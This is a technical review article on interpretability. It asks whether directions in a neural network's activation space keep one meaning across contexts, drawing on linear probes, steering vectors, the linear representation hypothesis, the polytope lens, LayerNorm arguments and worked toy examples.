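# Do neural network features keep one meaning across activation space, or only within a region?

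## What it means for a direction to have the same meaning everywhere

A neural network turns an input into long lists of numbers and transforms them, layer by layer, into an output. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers represent. Much of it treats a property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this statement is true", as a direction in the space of those numbers. The further an input lies along the direction, the more strongly the network represents the property. Researchers use such directions to monitor models and to change their behaviour. They usually find a direction using one set of inputs and then apply it to others, which works only if the direction has the same meaning for both.

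### Activations, directions and the tools that use them

Most of the evidence comes from transformer language models. Such a model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer then adds something to that vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the word "bank". Its vector starts with no information about the surrounding words and moves toward the riverbank sense as the layers add information from the nearby words "water", "mud" and "fish". A final linear map, the unembedding, turns the vector into a score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

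An activation is the vector at one layer and one position for a given input. Activation space is the space of all such vectors, and in current language models it often has more than a thousand dimensions (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). The context is the text before and around the position. A region is any part of activation space where the network behaves roughly uniformly. It may be a cluster of similar inputs, a zone where the network computes a single linear function, or one piece of a stratified space, which is made of pieces that differ in dimension, like a plane with a line through it.

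A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reserves the word for units that do not decompose into anything simpler, whereas *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate. The broader usage has the advantage of leaving open whether a feature is a single direction. A direction is a fixed unit vector in the activation space of one layer. The projection of an activation onto a direction is how far the activation lies along it, computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products.

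The most common tool for finding directions is the linear probe, a classifier trained on activations with known labels. It labels an activation h positive when w·h + b is above zero, where the weight vector w gives the probe's direction and b is an offset. Another method, the difference in means, needs less computation. It subtracts the average activation of inputs without a property from the average for inputs with it. Researchers score probes by accuracy or by AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks positive examples above negative ones. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means a perfectly reversed ranking. A transfer test applies a probe to a kind of input that was absent from its training data.

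Researchers use steering vectors to change a model's behaviour. They add a vector to the activations while the model runs, and if this works, the output shows more or less of some trait. These vectors, too, are often computed as a difference in means.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, to find features that are hard to identify by inspection. A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap only slightly and few features are active at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this arrangement superposition, and it makes single features hard to pick out. An SAE is a separate network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, whose entries are called SAE features. Beckmann and Queloz recount the best-known case, a Golden Gate Bridge feature that researchers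 found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on images of it. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

The last tool is the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each output changes as each entry of an activation changes. It is computed at one particular activation. The rates may be different at another, because the layers between the activation and the outputs contain nonlinear steps such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

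### The linear representation hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues gave the best-known form of the assumption behind these tools. In their account, each feature i has a direction W_i and, on a given input, a strength x_i, and the activation is the sum x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + … over all the features present. The features may be complicated functions of the text, but the activation is a linear function of their strengths. This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues count 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

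The formula doesn't specify which inputs it should hold for. The closest thing to a specification is a separate property that Elhage and colleagues call decomposability, under which the meaning of a feature is "not dependent on the value of other features". If "this is a legal document" counts as a feature, decomposability rules out a truth direction that means one thing in legal documents and another in recipes. But although they expect decomposability and linearity to be widespread, they don't claim that these properties hold for every feature and every input.

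*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that the field still has no consensus on the right formulation. Researchers often distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. The distinction also doesn't address whether a feature stays the same across contexts, since it can be a direction in one context and something else in another.

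Braun lists progressively stronger properties that a feature can have. The weakest, linearity, requires only that the feature correlate with the projection onto a direction "for some contexts". The next, universality, requires that the same direction apply across contexts and even languages. For example, the step from "actor" to "actress" would be parallel to the step from "homme" to "femme". Braun thinks it is almost certainly false that every feature of transformer language models is a universal direction with all the other ideal properties on the list, but finds good evidence that some features come close enough for practical use. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) formally defines the requirement that a direction stay constant and calls it directional invariance.

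Lee and colleagues propose to repair the hypothesis by requiring every claim to specify the model, the place in the model, the feature, and the distribution of inputs. The distribution matters because the same representation can score very differently on different test sets. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reached 75% accuracy on analogy questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", but fell below 30% on a larger set of analogies. Under their definition, a feature is linearly represented if some linear map recovers it with an average error below a stated tolerance. But an average can hide failure in one context. A probe that is right on every input from one context and wrong on every input from another still scores 95% if the first context supplies 95% of the inputs. Testing whether a direction keeps its meaning therefore requires a separate score for each region.

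### Same reading, same effect, one dictionary

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the linear representation hypothesis is several related claims. A feature may be a linear function applied to an activation, a displacement added to it, or one of the terms that sum to it. "The same everywhere" means something different for each.

The same-reading claim is that a projection onto the direction indicates the same property in every region. It is undermined if the projection ranks examples at chance or backwards in some region. Lower accuracy alone isn't evidence against it, because the right threshold may have changed while the direction still separates the examples. Suppose a probe with its threshold at zero gives negative examples a value of −1 and positive examples +1 in one context, but both values are 3 higher in another, at 2 and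 4. The probe now labels every input positive, so its accuracy on balanced classes falls to 50%, but its AUROC is still 1 because every positive example scores above every negative one.

The same-effect claim is that a push along the direction changes the output in the same way in every region. It is false if the same push raises the output in one region and lowers it, or leaves it unchanged, in another. Whether the effect is the same also depends on how it is measured. A push that always adds 2 to the log-odds of a word has a constant effect in log-odds, but it raises a probability of 50% to 88% and a probability of 98% only to 99.7%.

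The one-dictionary claim is that a single set of directions can describe activations in every region, using only a few directions for each activation. Without that sparsity requirement the claim would be trivial, since any thousand independent directions describe a thousand-dimensional space completely. Evidence against the claim would be a region where a general dictionary leaves large errors, or needs many more directions per activation, while a dictionary of the same size made for that region does well. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) instead models activation space as a collection of regions, each with a centre and its own pattern of variation around it. It fits this regional description to activations from two openly available language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and often steers them more strongly than SAEs do. That makes the regional description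 a serious alternative, but better steering is only indirect evidence about whether one sparse dictionary could have described the same activations.

A probe's weights, which read a feature, and a steering vector, which changes it, are different kinds of object, although both are lists of numbers of the same length. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap. Let "cat" be (1, 0) and "happy" be (0.6, 0.8). A probe that measures "cat" without interference from "happy" must be perpendicular to the "happy" direction. One such probe is (1, −0.75), which gives 1 on "cat" and 0 on "happy". But increasing "cat" alone requires adding (1, 0). Adding the probe's weights instead raises "cat" by about 1.56 and lowers "happy" by about 0.94. Yao and colleagues make the point in general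 terms, using a change of coordinates. If we rewrite all activations as h′ = Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings.

The two claims also differ in a second way. A probe shows that an activation contains information about a property, but Lee and colleagues stress that this doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses that information. A direction could therefore give the same reading in every context without having an effect in any of them.

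Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, prove that reading and effect agree in every context for the last vector in a language model, just before the unembedding. They assume that a concept such as male versus female has a constant direction among the output words, so that the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". It follows that the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are a positive multiple of the vector's projection onto that direction, whatever the context. Adding a suitable companion vector raises the odds of the female word in every context without changing the choice on any concept that can vary independently, such as English versus French. The proof works because only the unembedding and the softmax stand between this vector and the output. It does not cover earlier layers,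 where probes and steering vectors work best in most of the experiments that Lee and colleagues survey. The concept in the proof is also a property of the next word, which is not always the property of the input that a researcher wants to track.

### A toy example with two contexts

Let a concept c take the value +1 or −1, and let a context s be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. A researcher with labelled data only from context 0 fits a difference-in-means probe, sets its threshold at zero, and tests it in context 1. The table gives four ways a network might store c, and the probe is perfect in context 0 for all of them.

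| Arrangement | Activation in context 0 | Activation in context 1 | Accuracy of the context 0 probe in context 1 | Best accuracy of any linear probe over both contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | (c, 0) | (c, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| Orthogonal directions | (c, 0) | (0, c) | 50% | 100% |
| Flipped direction | (c, 0) | (−c, 1) | 0% | 75% |
| Flipped direction plus a constant one | (c, 0, c/2) | (−c, 1, c/2) | 0% | 100% |

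If both contexts share a direction u, everything learned in context 0 transfers to context 1. If they use orthogonal directions u1 = (1, 0) and u2 = (0, 1), the probe on u1 gives zero for every input from context 1, so it can only guess there. The sum u1 + u2 gives c in both contexts, so a direction with the same reading everywhere does exist. It can't be identified from context 0 data alone, because the second coordinate never changes there.

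In the flipped arrangement, the second coordinate marks the context, and the first is c in context 0 and −c in context 1. This is the XOR pattern, a standard example of a problem that no linear classifier can solve. The positive points, (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and the negative points, (−1, 0) and (1, 1), have the same midpoint, (0, 0.5). A linear probe that got all four points right would have to score that midpoint both above and below zero. A linear probe can get three right, for instance by labelling a point positive when the first coordinate plus twice the second exceeds zero, so the maximum accuracy is 75%.

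A network can still compute c from these coordinates. If h1 and h2 are the two coordinates, the product h1(1 − 2h2) equals c in both contexts, and a few nonlinear layers can compute it. If they do, the slope of the output with respect to h1, which is an entry of the Jacobian, is 1 − 2h2. This is +1 in context 0 and −1 in context 1, so pushing along the first coordinate moves the output toward c = +1 in one context and toward c = −1 in the other. The same-effect claim therefore fails for this direction, as does the same-reading claim. Yet a single dictionary with entries (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds all four points exactly, using at most two entries at a time. A dictionary can therefore cover every region even when one of its entries has opposite meanings in two of them.

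Something close to the flipped arrangement has turned up in a real network. Lee and colleagues review an early experiment by Nanda and co-workers on a language-model-style network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. Probes for "my disc" against "your disc", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99%. The two players take turns, so "mine" means black at one move and white at the next: the colour is the concept, and whose turn it is plays the part of s. (The closeness of 75% to the toy ceiling is probably an accident, since real boards offer a probe many more cues.)

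The Othello result also shows that whether a direction changes meaning can depend on how the feature is defined. In the flipped arrangement, the first coordinate always carries the product of c and (1 − 2s), in both contexts. A researcher who takes that product as the feature will find that the direction's meaning is constant. Elhage and colleagues likewise observe that whether a representation is linear depends on what one considers the features to be. In Othello, redefining the feature revealed how the network keeps track of the board. Redefinition helps less when the property has been chosen for a practical purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a statement is true gains little from a direction that tracks "true, unless the context is of type 1" if they can't also determine the context.

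If a third coordinate carries c at half strength in both contexts, the direction (0, 0, 1) scores 100% everywhere. The researcher with data from context 0 will not find it, because there the first and third coordinates move together. The difference in means points along (2, 0, 1), with most of its weight on the first coordinate, whose sign flips in context 1. In context 1 that probe gives −2c + c/2, which always has the wrong sign, so its accuracy is 0%, the same as in the plain flipped arrangement, where no constant direction exists.

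The outcome depends entirely on the strength of the third coordinate. At half strength, the probe fails completely. At equal strength, the two contributions cancel in context 1 and the probe performs at chance. At double strength, it transfers perfectly. The constant direction is present and equally reliable in all three cases, so failed transfer shows only that a particular probe did not find a global direction; one may still exist.

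Real probes can also fail because of correlations in their training data. Park and colleagues point out that if the French text in a probe's training data were disproportionately about men, a probe for the subject's gender could learn to detect language as well as gender. It would then make errors wherever that correlation didn't hold. Those errors would come from the training data and would not be evidence about how the network represents gender.

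A better test pools labelled data from both contexts. In the plain flipped arrangement, the pooled difference in means is exactly zero because the average positive and the average negative coincide. With the third coordinate added, the difference is (0, 0, 1), which is the constant direction. But in a space of several thousand dimensions, a linear probe can separate almost any few hundred points, whatever their labels, so a pooled probe must be tested on held-out examples. If a probe fails to transfer and a pooled probe also fails on held-out examples, that is much stronger evidence against a global direction than failed transfer alone. This matters when interpreting truth probes that fail on a new kind of statement.

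A probe that transfers between some contexts can still fail in another. If we add a context 2 to the shared-direction example, with activation (−c, 0), the results for contexts 0 and 1 don't change, but the probe is wrong on every input from context 2. Pooling can help only if the pooled data includes that context, and we can't get a list of the contexts that matter from the activations. Even a probe that has passed on ten kinds of text therefore needs to be tested on an eleventh.

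## Two arguments from network architecture: fixed weights and linear regions

Tests cannot cover every context, so a proof that directions must keep their meaning would be valuable. Some researchers look for one in the network's architecture. They argue that because the weights are the same for every input, any feature the network uses in many contexts must have a fixed place in activation space. Others argue from the network's nonlinear steps that a direction reliably keeps its meaning only within a region.

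### Why fixed weights favour fixed directions

Each transformer layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. In an attention head, the query-key (QK) circuit sets the weight on each earlier position, and the output-value (OV) circuit multiplies the vectors at those positions by a fixed matrix. An MLP also first multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, and the unembedding is a fixed matrix too.

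Suppose an MLP neuron must activate whenever the text is in French. It computes ReLU(w·h + b), with the same w and b in legal documents and in recipes. If the network stored "French" along one direction in legal documents and along a perpendicular one in recipes, w would have to overlap with both, or the network would need a second neuron. Every other neuron and head that uses the feature would also have to handle both directions. A shared direction uses less of the network's capacity, so training should favour it.

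Saurez and colleagues add an argument from capacity. A model may have about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only about 4,000 dimensions, so most tokens can't have their own direction and must share components, such as a "mammal" direction common to "cat" and "dog". Each token's score is then a weighted sum of projections onto shared directions, and the unembedding uses the same directions in every context. This arrangement is the most efficient if few features are active at once, but a trained network may not learn it.

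### The invariant subspace theorem

Saurez and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that fixed structure is a necessity and not just a tendency. They define a context as a sequence of tokens together with a position of interest, and a semantic feature as a function f that assigns a value to every context, such as the country it describes. A feature is communicable if at least two different contexts share a value and a linear readout recovers the value in all contexts. For the unembedding matrix W_U, this means that there is one fixed vector φ such that

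φᵀ W_U h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c,

where h(c) is the activation and g turns each value of the feature into a number. (For the readout to recover the value, g has to give different values different numbers.)

A communicable feature has contextual invariance if the information about it lies in the same subspace (a line or plane through the origin, or a higher-dimensional equivalent) in every context. This subspace can depend only on the feature and the model's weights. If it is a line, the feature has directional invariance.

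The theorem is that every communicable feature has contextual invariance. It assumes that layers add their outputs to the residual stream, the OV circuit and the unembedding are linear, the model uses the same parameters at every position, and token scores are a linear function of the final activation. The proof combines φ with the interface's matrix W into one vector, w = Wᵀφ, so the readout is w·h(c). Two contexts in which the feature has the same value give the same readout, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The proof then splits each activation into a part that determines the readout and a remainder perpendicular to w. The subspace is the span of the parts that determine the readout.

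The theorem's conclusion follows almost immediately from the definition of a communicable feature, which already requires one readout to work in every context. That requirement is the same-reading claim, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether a concept such as truth has the same reading everywhere without first showing that the concept is communicable. In the flipped arrangement of the toy example, no linear readout recovers the concept in both contexts, so the concept isn't communicable and the theorem doesn't apply.

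The theorem also doesn't require the network to write a feature along the same direction each time. In the toy example, the network writes the concept along orthogonal directions in the two contexts. The concept is communicable because the sum of the two directions recovers it in both contexts, but a probe fitted in one context is useless in the other. Even for communicable features, the theorem guarantees only that a constant readout exists, and researchers still have to find it.

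The invariant subspace may also have more than one dimension. Saurez and colleagues argue that a feature with K linearly separable values needs at most K − 1 dimensions, which would make every yes-or-no feature a single direction. But their proof covers only one representative activation per value, such as the average. Any two averages lie on a line, even if the activations from individual contexts are scattered far from it. They acknowledge that they have not shown when a subspace reduces to a single direction.

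A direction can change meaning even when the plane it lies in is fixed. Suppose a network stores the numbers 0 to 96 at equal intervals around a circle. The plane of the circle is the same in every context, but the step from 0 to 1 points almost exactly opposite to the step from 48 to 49, so no single direction means "larger by one".

Another complication is LayerNorm, a normalisation step that most transformers apply before each attention layer, each MLP and the unembedding. It subtracts the mean of an activation's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Saurez and colleagues prove that a fixed direction before this step becomes another fixed direction after it, unless subtracting the mean removes it entirely. But the step also divides the feature's strength by the standard deviation, which depends on everything else in the activation.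 If two activations carry a feature at strengths 2 and 3 and have standard deviations 1 and 2, the strengths after normalisation are 2 and 1.5, so their order reverses even though the feature still has the same direction in both activations.

The theorem also leaves out the QK circuit, because features that work through nonlinear gating may not have the same invariance. Before the softmax, the attention score from position i to position j is (W_Q h_i)·(W_K h_j), which equals h_j·(W_Kᵀ W_Q h_i). The direction in h_j that affects the score is therefore W_Kᵀ W_Q h_i, which changes with the activation at position i even though both weight matrices are fixed.

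### Experiments with linear and nonlinear readers

If linear readers force features into fixed subspaces, a network with a nonlinear reader should not need to keep them there. Saurez and colleagues tested this by training a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear unembedding. They also trained a linear probe on the same activations, without letting the probe influence the network. On held-out problems, the MLP reached about 95% accuracy and the probe about 20%. With other random seeds, some networks arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded in exactly those runs.

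This is good evidence that the type of reader matters. It also limits how far the argument extends to ordinary language models, because the MLPs inside a transformer are nonlinear readers too, and a feature that only MLPs use might not need a linear representation. The probe's 20% accuracy is well above the 1% expected from guessing among 97 answers, so some linear structure remained even in the runs that count as failures.

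The other experiments tested for fixed directions in trained language models. If "France" has one direction in every context, the activation for the word should point the same way as the activation for "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Saurez and colleagues compared the activations of class names with those of descriptions that never mention the name. In most of Llama3-8B's attention heads, the name was closer to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes. The share of heads ranged from 86.0% for cartoon characters to 97.6% for animals.

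They then used the names as a classifier. They subtracted the average activation over all the class names from each name's activation, and assigned each description to the class with the largest projection. Because this involves no training, it tests transfer from single words to descriptions. The table gives the accuracy of the best attention head for each task, alongside chance accuracy.

| Task | Guessing | Llama3-8B | Llama3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 Small |
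|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 17% | 89% | 92% | 98% | 88% |
| Animals | 17% | 84% | 72% | 76% | 25% |
| Countries | 20% | 83% | 80% | 81% | 38% |
| Companies | 25% | 80% | 75% | 79% | 29% |
| Authors | 17% | 63% | 54% | 46% | 20% |
| Fruits | 25% | 59% | 61% | 65% | 34% |
| Cartoon characters | 17% | 54% | 44% | 47% | 21% |
| Emotions | 17% | 52% | 47% | 50% | 17% |

The three larger models score far above chance on every task, which is hard to explain unless names and descriptions share some directions. But these are the best results among many heads (1,024 in Llama3-8B), and even the best heads got about half of the emotion examples wrong. GPT-2 Small is close to chance on most tasks other than languages. It has the same linear interfaces as the larger models, so if the architecture made these directions necessary, we would expect them there too. A defender can reply that a small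 model may not represent these classes well in any form. GPT-2 Small's own answers support this on some tasks, with only 35% correct on animals and 13% on authors when scored by the likelihood of each class name.

Saurez and colleagues also examined "Apple", which names both a fruit and a company. They pooled the fruit and company descriptions and classified them using either a single vector for "Apple" or separate vectors for "Fruit apple" and "Company Apple". Accuracy was 69% with the single vector and 65.7% with the separate ones. They conclude that the word's activation contains both meanings and that context changes only their strengths. The similar scores are consistent with this conclusion, but they don't show whether a push toward the fruit meaning would work in a text about the company.

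### Why fixed readers do not guarantee fixed effects

In the same theory, adding λ times a feature's direction d to the activation changes the score of token t by λ w_t·d, where w_t is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. This change is the same in every context, which Saurez and colleagues present as the theoretical basis for steering. But the result, like the proof by Park and colleagues, doesn't cover earlier layers, where researchers usually steer.

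An undated technical note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, explains how adding a vector v to the residual stream after layer q affects the final activation. The stream carries v forward, because each layer only adds to it. But every layer after q now receives a different input, so it adds something different from before. MLPs and normalisation make those differences nonlinear, and attention brings in information from other positions. The total change in the final activation is therefore not just v, nor in general any simple function of v.

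The note also argues that the additive structure of the residual stream proves much less than people assume. An ordinary network without residual connections is also a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with weight 1 on the latest layer and 0 on the others, but this does not show that its behaviour is linear. The note acknowledges that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions on which additive pushes work well. It recommends judging steering by its results and no longer citing the architecture to support it.

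### The polytope lens

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, focus on the network's nonlinear steps. A ReLU neuron is on at one side of the flat boundary w·h + b = 0 in activation space and off at the other. The boundaries of many neurons together divide the space into polytopes, regions with flat sides. Inside one polytope no neuron switches, so the network is a single affine map, which multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. If that matrix is A in one polytope and B in another, moving the activation by v changes the output by Av in the first and by Bv in the second, and nothing in the architecture makes these changes equal.

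Each polytope has a spline code, a list of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on. The codes of neighbouring polytopes differ for only one neuron, so their maps are usually similar. Black and colleagues therefore don't expect meaning to change at every boundary. They suggest that a feature corresponds to a group of nearby polytopes with similar maps, and that directions may describe features well within such a group.

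Their first experiment used InceptionV1, an image classifier. They took the activation that an image produced in a hidden layer, multiplied the whole vector by a constant, and ran the rest of the network. If direction determines meaning and length determines only intensity, the predicted class should stay the same. But scaling changed the prediction, for example from cougar to cheetah when they scaled up the activation from an image of a cougar. They concluded that the directions view needs a "distribution of validity", a range of activations within which a direction represents the right feature. The view itself doesn't specify that range.

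Confusing a cougar with a cheetah is at least a plausible error, and Black and colleagues count such related errors in favour of directions. The experiment also changes only the length of an activation, often well beyond what natural images produce. It doesn't compare the effect of one feature direction in two ordinary contexts.

They proposed that polytope boundaries mark the limits of validity, and made three predictions:

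- A polysemantic direction, meaning one that responds to several unrelated things, should pass through several regions that each have a single meaning.
- Boundaries should be denser between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class.
- When they rescale an activation, the predicted class should change where boundaries are dense.

Black and colleagues grouped nearby activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2 Small. Most groups had a single recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. Grouping the spline codes gave similar results. But they also extracted 64 directions from a layer of GPT-2 Small with non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard method, and these were also largely monosemantic (having one meaning each). They accept that some directions seem coherent across all the polytopes of a layer. This is evidence against a strong version of their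 view, in which directions would routinely change meaning from one polytope to the next.

The grouping result is also weaker evidence for the polytope view than it looks. In the online discussion of the article, one commenter pointed out that it is unsurprising for similar inputs to have similar activations. Strong evidence would be a single polysemantic direction along which the projections fall into separate clusters, each with its own clear meaning. Sharkey, a co-author, had explained that the team grouped whole activation vectors, so the published result does not provide this evidence.

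To test the second prediction, they counted the neurons that differed between the spline codes of two images and divided by the distance between the images' activations. In a trained network, this density was lower for two images of the same class than for two images of different classes, but this was not true in an untrained network. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew in later layers.

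The third prediction mostly failed. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activation and the origin, and became sparser as the activation grew. But the predicted class often changed farther out, where boundaries were sparse. Black and colleagues conclude that boundaries mark at most the inner limit of validity. They suggest that large activations can move a long way in later layers even when the map changes little.

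Part of the explanation may simply be that an affine map includes a constant. If multiplying an activation by s gives two classes scores of 2s and s + 1.5, the second class wins at s = 1, by 2.5 to 2, and the first wins at s = 2, by 4 to 3.5. The prediction changes without any neuron switching on or off, so a change of class under rescaling does not prove that the activation has entered a region with a different map.

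### The replies and the authors' answers

The first criticism in the online discussion was that rescaling takes the network outside the range it was trained on. Later layers never learned to handle activations of that size, so it is unsurprising that they fail. One of the authors agreed. On this view, the result is surprising only to someone who treats features as directions with no limit on their range. The experiment is therefore a good reason to state a range, but it gives little evidence that directions fail within it.

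A commenter with experience of transformers argued that LayerNorm should make training favour meaningful directions over meaningful polytopes. LayerNorm rescales the activation every time a layer uses it. This is harmless if features are directions, but if they are polytopes, it may move the activation into the wrong one. The network can't easily control the rescaling, because its size depends on every feature present. Sharkey found this argument reasonable, but said that the authors had not thought much about LayerNorm. He added that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. If every boundary passes through the origin, the polytopes extend outward without limit and are essentially directions.

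That last point holds for rescaling h but not for adding a vector to it. When every boundary passes through the origin, whether a neuron is on depends on the sign of w·h, which multiplying h by a positive number can't change but adding a vector can. The function |x|, which equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has its only boundary at the origin. Adding 0.2 to x raises |x| from 0.5 to 0.7 at x = 0.5 and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3 at x = −0.5.

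A later forum post, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, turned the LayerNorm reply into a geometric argument. LayerNorm sends all activations on the same ray from the origin to the same point on a sphere. The MLP that follows therefore applies one affine map to the whole ray, which is what the post means by "monosemantic". A commenter asked whether this covers only activations that consist of a single direction. If other features are present, adding the direction moves the activation to a new point on the sphere, possibly in a different linear region. The post's author agreed. The argument therefore addresses the rescaling experiment for a single MLP, but it doesn't establish whether a feature direction has the same effect alongside different features.

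Even the answer about rescaling doesn't carry over to a whole transformer. Suppose we multiply the residual stream h by 10 before an MLP. LayerNorm cancels the factor, so the MLP adds the same vector m as before, and the stream becomes 10h + m instead of h + m. The MLP's contribution is now ten times smaller relative to h, so later layers receive an activation that points in a different direction.

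LayerNorm is also a nonlinear step that a network can compute with, as ReLU is. The forum post *Re-Examining LayerNorm* compares calling it mere normalisation to describing ReLU as "just making things nonnegative". *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that fine-tuning can remove all LayerNorm steps from every GPT-2 model, with cross-entropy loss rising by only 0.03 for the largest, GPT-2 XL. This shows that the models' performance doesn't depend on continual rescaling. It doesn't refute the argument about training, because these models had LayerNorm while they learned their features.

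The commenter who raised LayerNorm also objected that the polytope view misdescribes the approach of researchers who interpret directions. These researchers accept that networks are nonlinear. They interpret directions at points between the nonlinear steps, and study how each step turns one set of meaningful directions into another. A purely linear network could only produce mixtures of existing features. Any ReLU network, even one with random weights, divides its space into polytopes, so their existence doesn't show that they are the useful unit of explanation. This is a strong defence of reading directions layer by layer. It is less useful for predicting how pushing along a direction will affect the output, because the change has to pass through all the remaining nonlinear steps.

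Giving up on directions would also make it harder to combine features. Another commenter asked how anyone could use polytopes to take what photographs of sunny days have in common and combine it with a photograph of a duck. With directions, we can add the "sunny" vector. Sharkey called this one of the major open questions. He suggested looking for directions among spline codes, but expected them to interact, so that adding them wouldn't always work. The article also leaves open whether the benefits of regional descriptions outweigh their drawbacks, and how to treat attention, which multiplies activations from different positions. Smooth alternatives to ReLU, such as the GELU function common in language models, blur the boundaries, so that the map at any point is a weighted average of the maps for several regions. In episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Sharkey described his work on a method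 that decomposes a network's parameters instead of its activations.

### One direction, fixed weights, opposite effects

A network with two neurons is enough to show how both arguments can be right. Let

y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1).

We can think of x as how hot the weather is in a text, and y as the score for the word "warm". The weights never change. Below x = 0 both neurons are off, and y is 0. Between 0 and 1 only the first is on, and y = x. Above 1 both are on, and y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. The x-axis is therefore divided into three polytopes, where the slope of y is 0, 1 and −1. The table shows the effect of adding 0.2 to x.

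| x before | x after | y before | y after | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

A higher x means hotter weather in every row, so its interpretation stays the same. But the same push makes "warm" more likely in a cool text and less likely in a hot one. In the third row, the slope at x = 0.9 is 1, which predicts a rise of 0.2, but the push crosses a boundary and the gain cancels out. A Jacobian correctly predicts the effect of a small enough push but can be wrong about a larger one.

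So far only the amount of heat has changed. Now let the activation have two coordinates, a feature a and a context s, and let both neurons receive their sum, x = a + s. A probe with weights (1, 0) recovers a correctly for any s. With a = 0.5 and s = 0, raising a by 0.2 takes y from 0.5 to 0.7. With a = 0.5 and s = 1, the same increase takes y from 0.5 to 0.3. The feature, its starting value, the increase and the neurons' weights are the same in both cases, so the change in context alone reverses the effect.

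In the flipped arrangement of the earlier toy example, the direction's reading and its effect reversed together. Here, a probe would pass every transfer test, but steering along the same direction would still have the opposite of its intended effect. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that steering will work in a new context, and a steering failure is weak evidence that the direction has changed its meaning. Finding out how often real language models behave like this requires measuring their Jacobians in many contexts, because it can't be determined from their architecture.

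A better dictionary wouldn't remove the problem either. The entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) describe every activation in the example exactly, yet the effect of the first still depends on how much of the second is present. Black and colleagues make the same argument about superposition in large networks. Even with a complete list of feature directions, researchers would still have to check what a feature does in combination with others, because different combinations would overlap differently and activate different sets of neurons.

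## Token embeddings that do not form a manifold

Polytopes divide activation space according to which neurons are on. Activations may also fall into regions because the part of the space they occupy has many dimensions in some places and few in others. If so, a direction might change meaning from one place to another, though the uneven geometry alone would not prove that it does. The most direct evidence for such geometry comes from token embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to the tokens in its vocabulary before any layer has processed them.

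### Measuring dimension by counting neighbours

A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up and has the same number of dimensions everywhere, like the surface of a sphere. A plane with a line through it is not a manifold, because no neighbourhood of the crossing point looks like a flat sheet or a straight line. The manifold hypothesis is that data lie close to a low-dimensional manifold that curves only gently. Robinson, Dey and Chiang point out in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) that much AI research assumes this without testing it.

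Without the requirement of gentle curvature, the hypothesis could never fail, because any finite set of points lies on a single smooth curve if the curve can bend sharply enough. Robinson and colleagues limit the bending through the manifold's reach, a distance that is small when the manifold bends tightly.

The test relies on how volume grows with radius. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the length inside it on a line, quadruples the area on a plane, and multiplies the volume by eight in three dimensions. In n dimensions, volume is proportional to rⁿ, so a plot of volume against radius on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope n. For token embeddings, the test uses the number of tokens within the radius in place of volume. If a token has 10 neighbours within radius 1 and 80 within radius 2, the slope is log(80/10) / log(2/1) = 3, so the space around the token appears to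 be three-dimensional.

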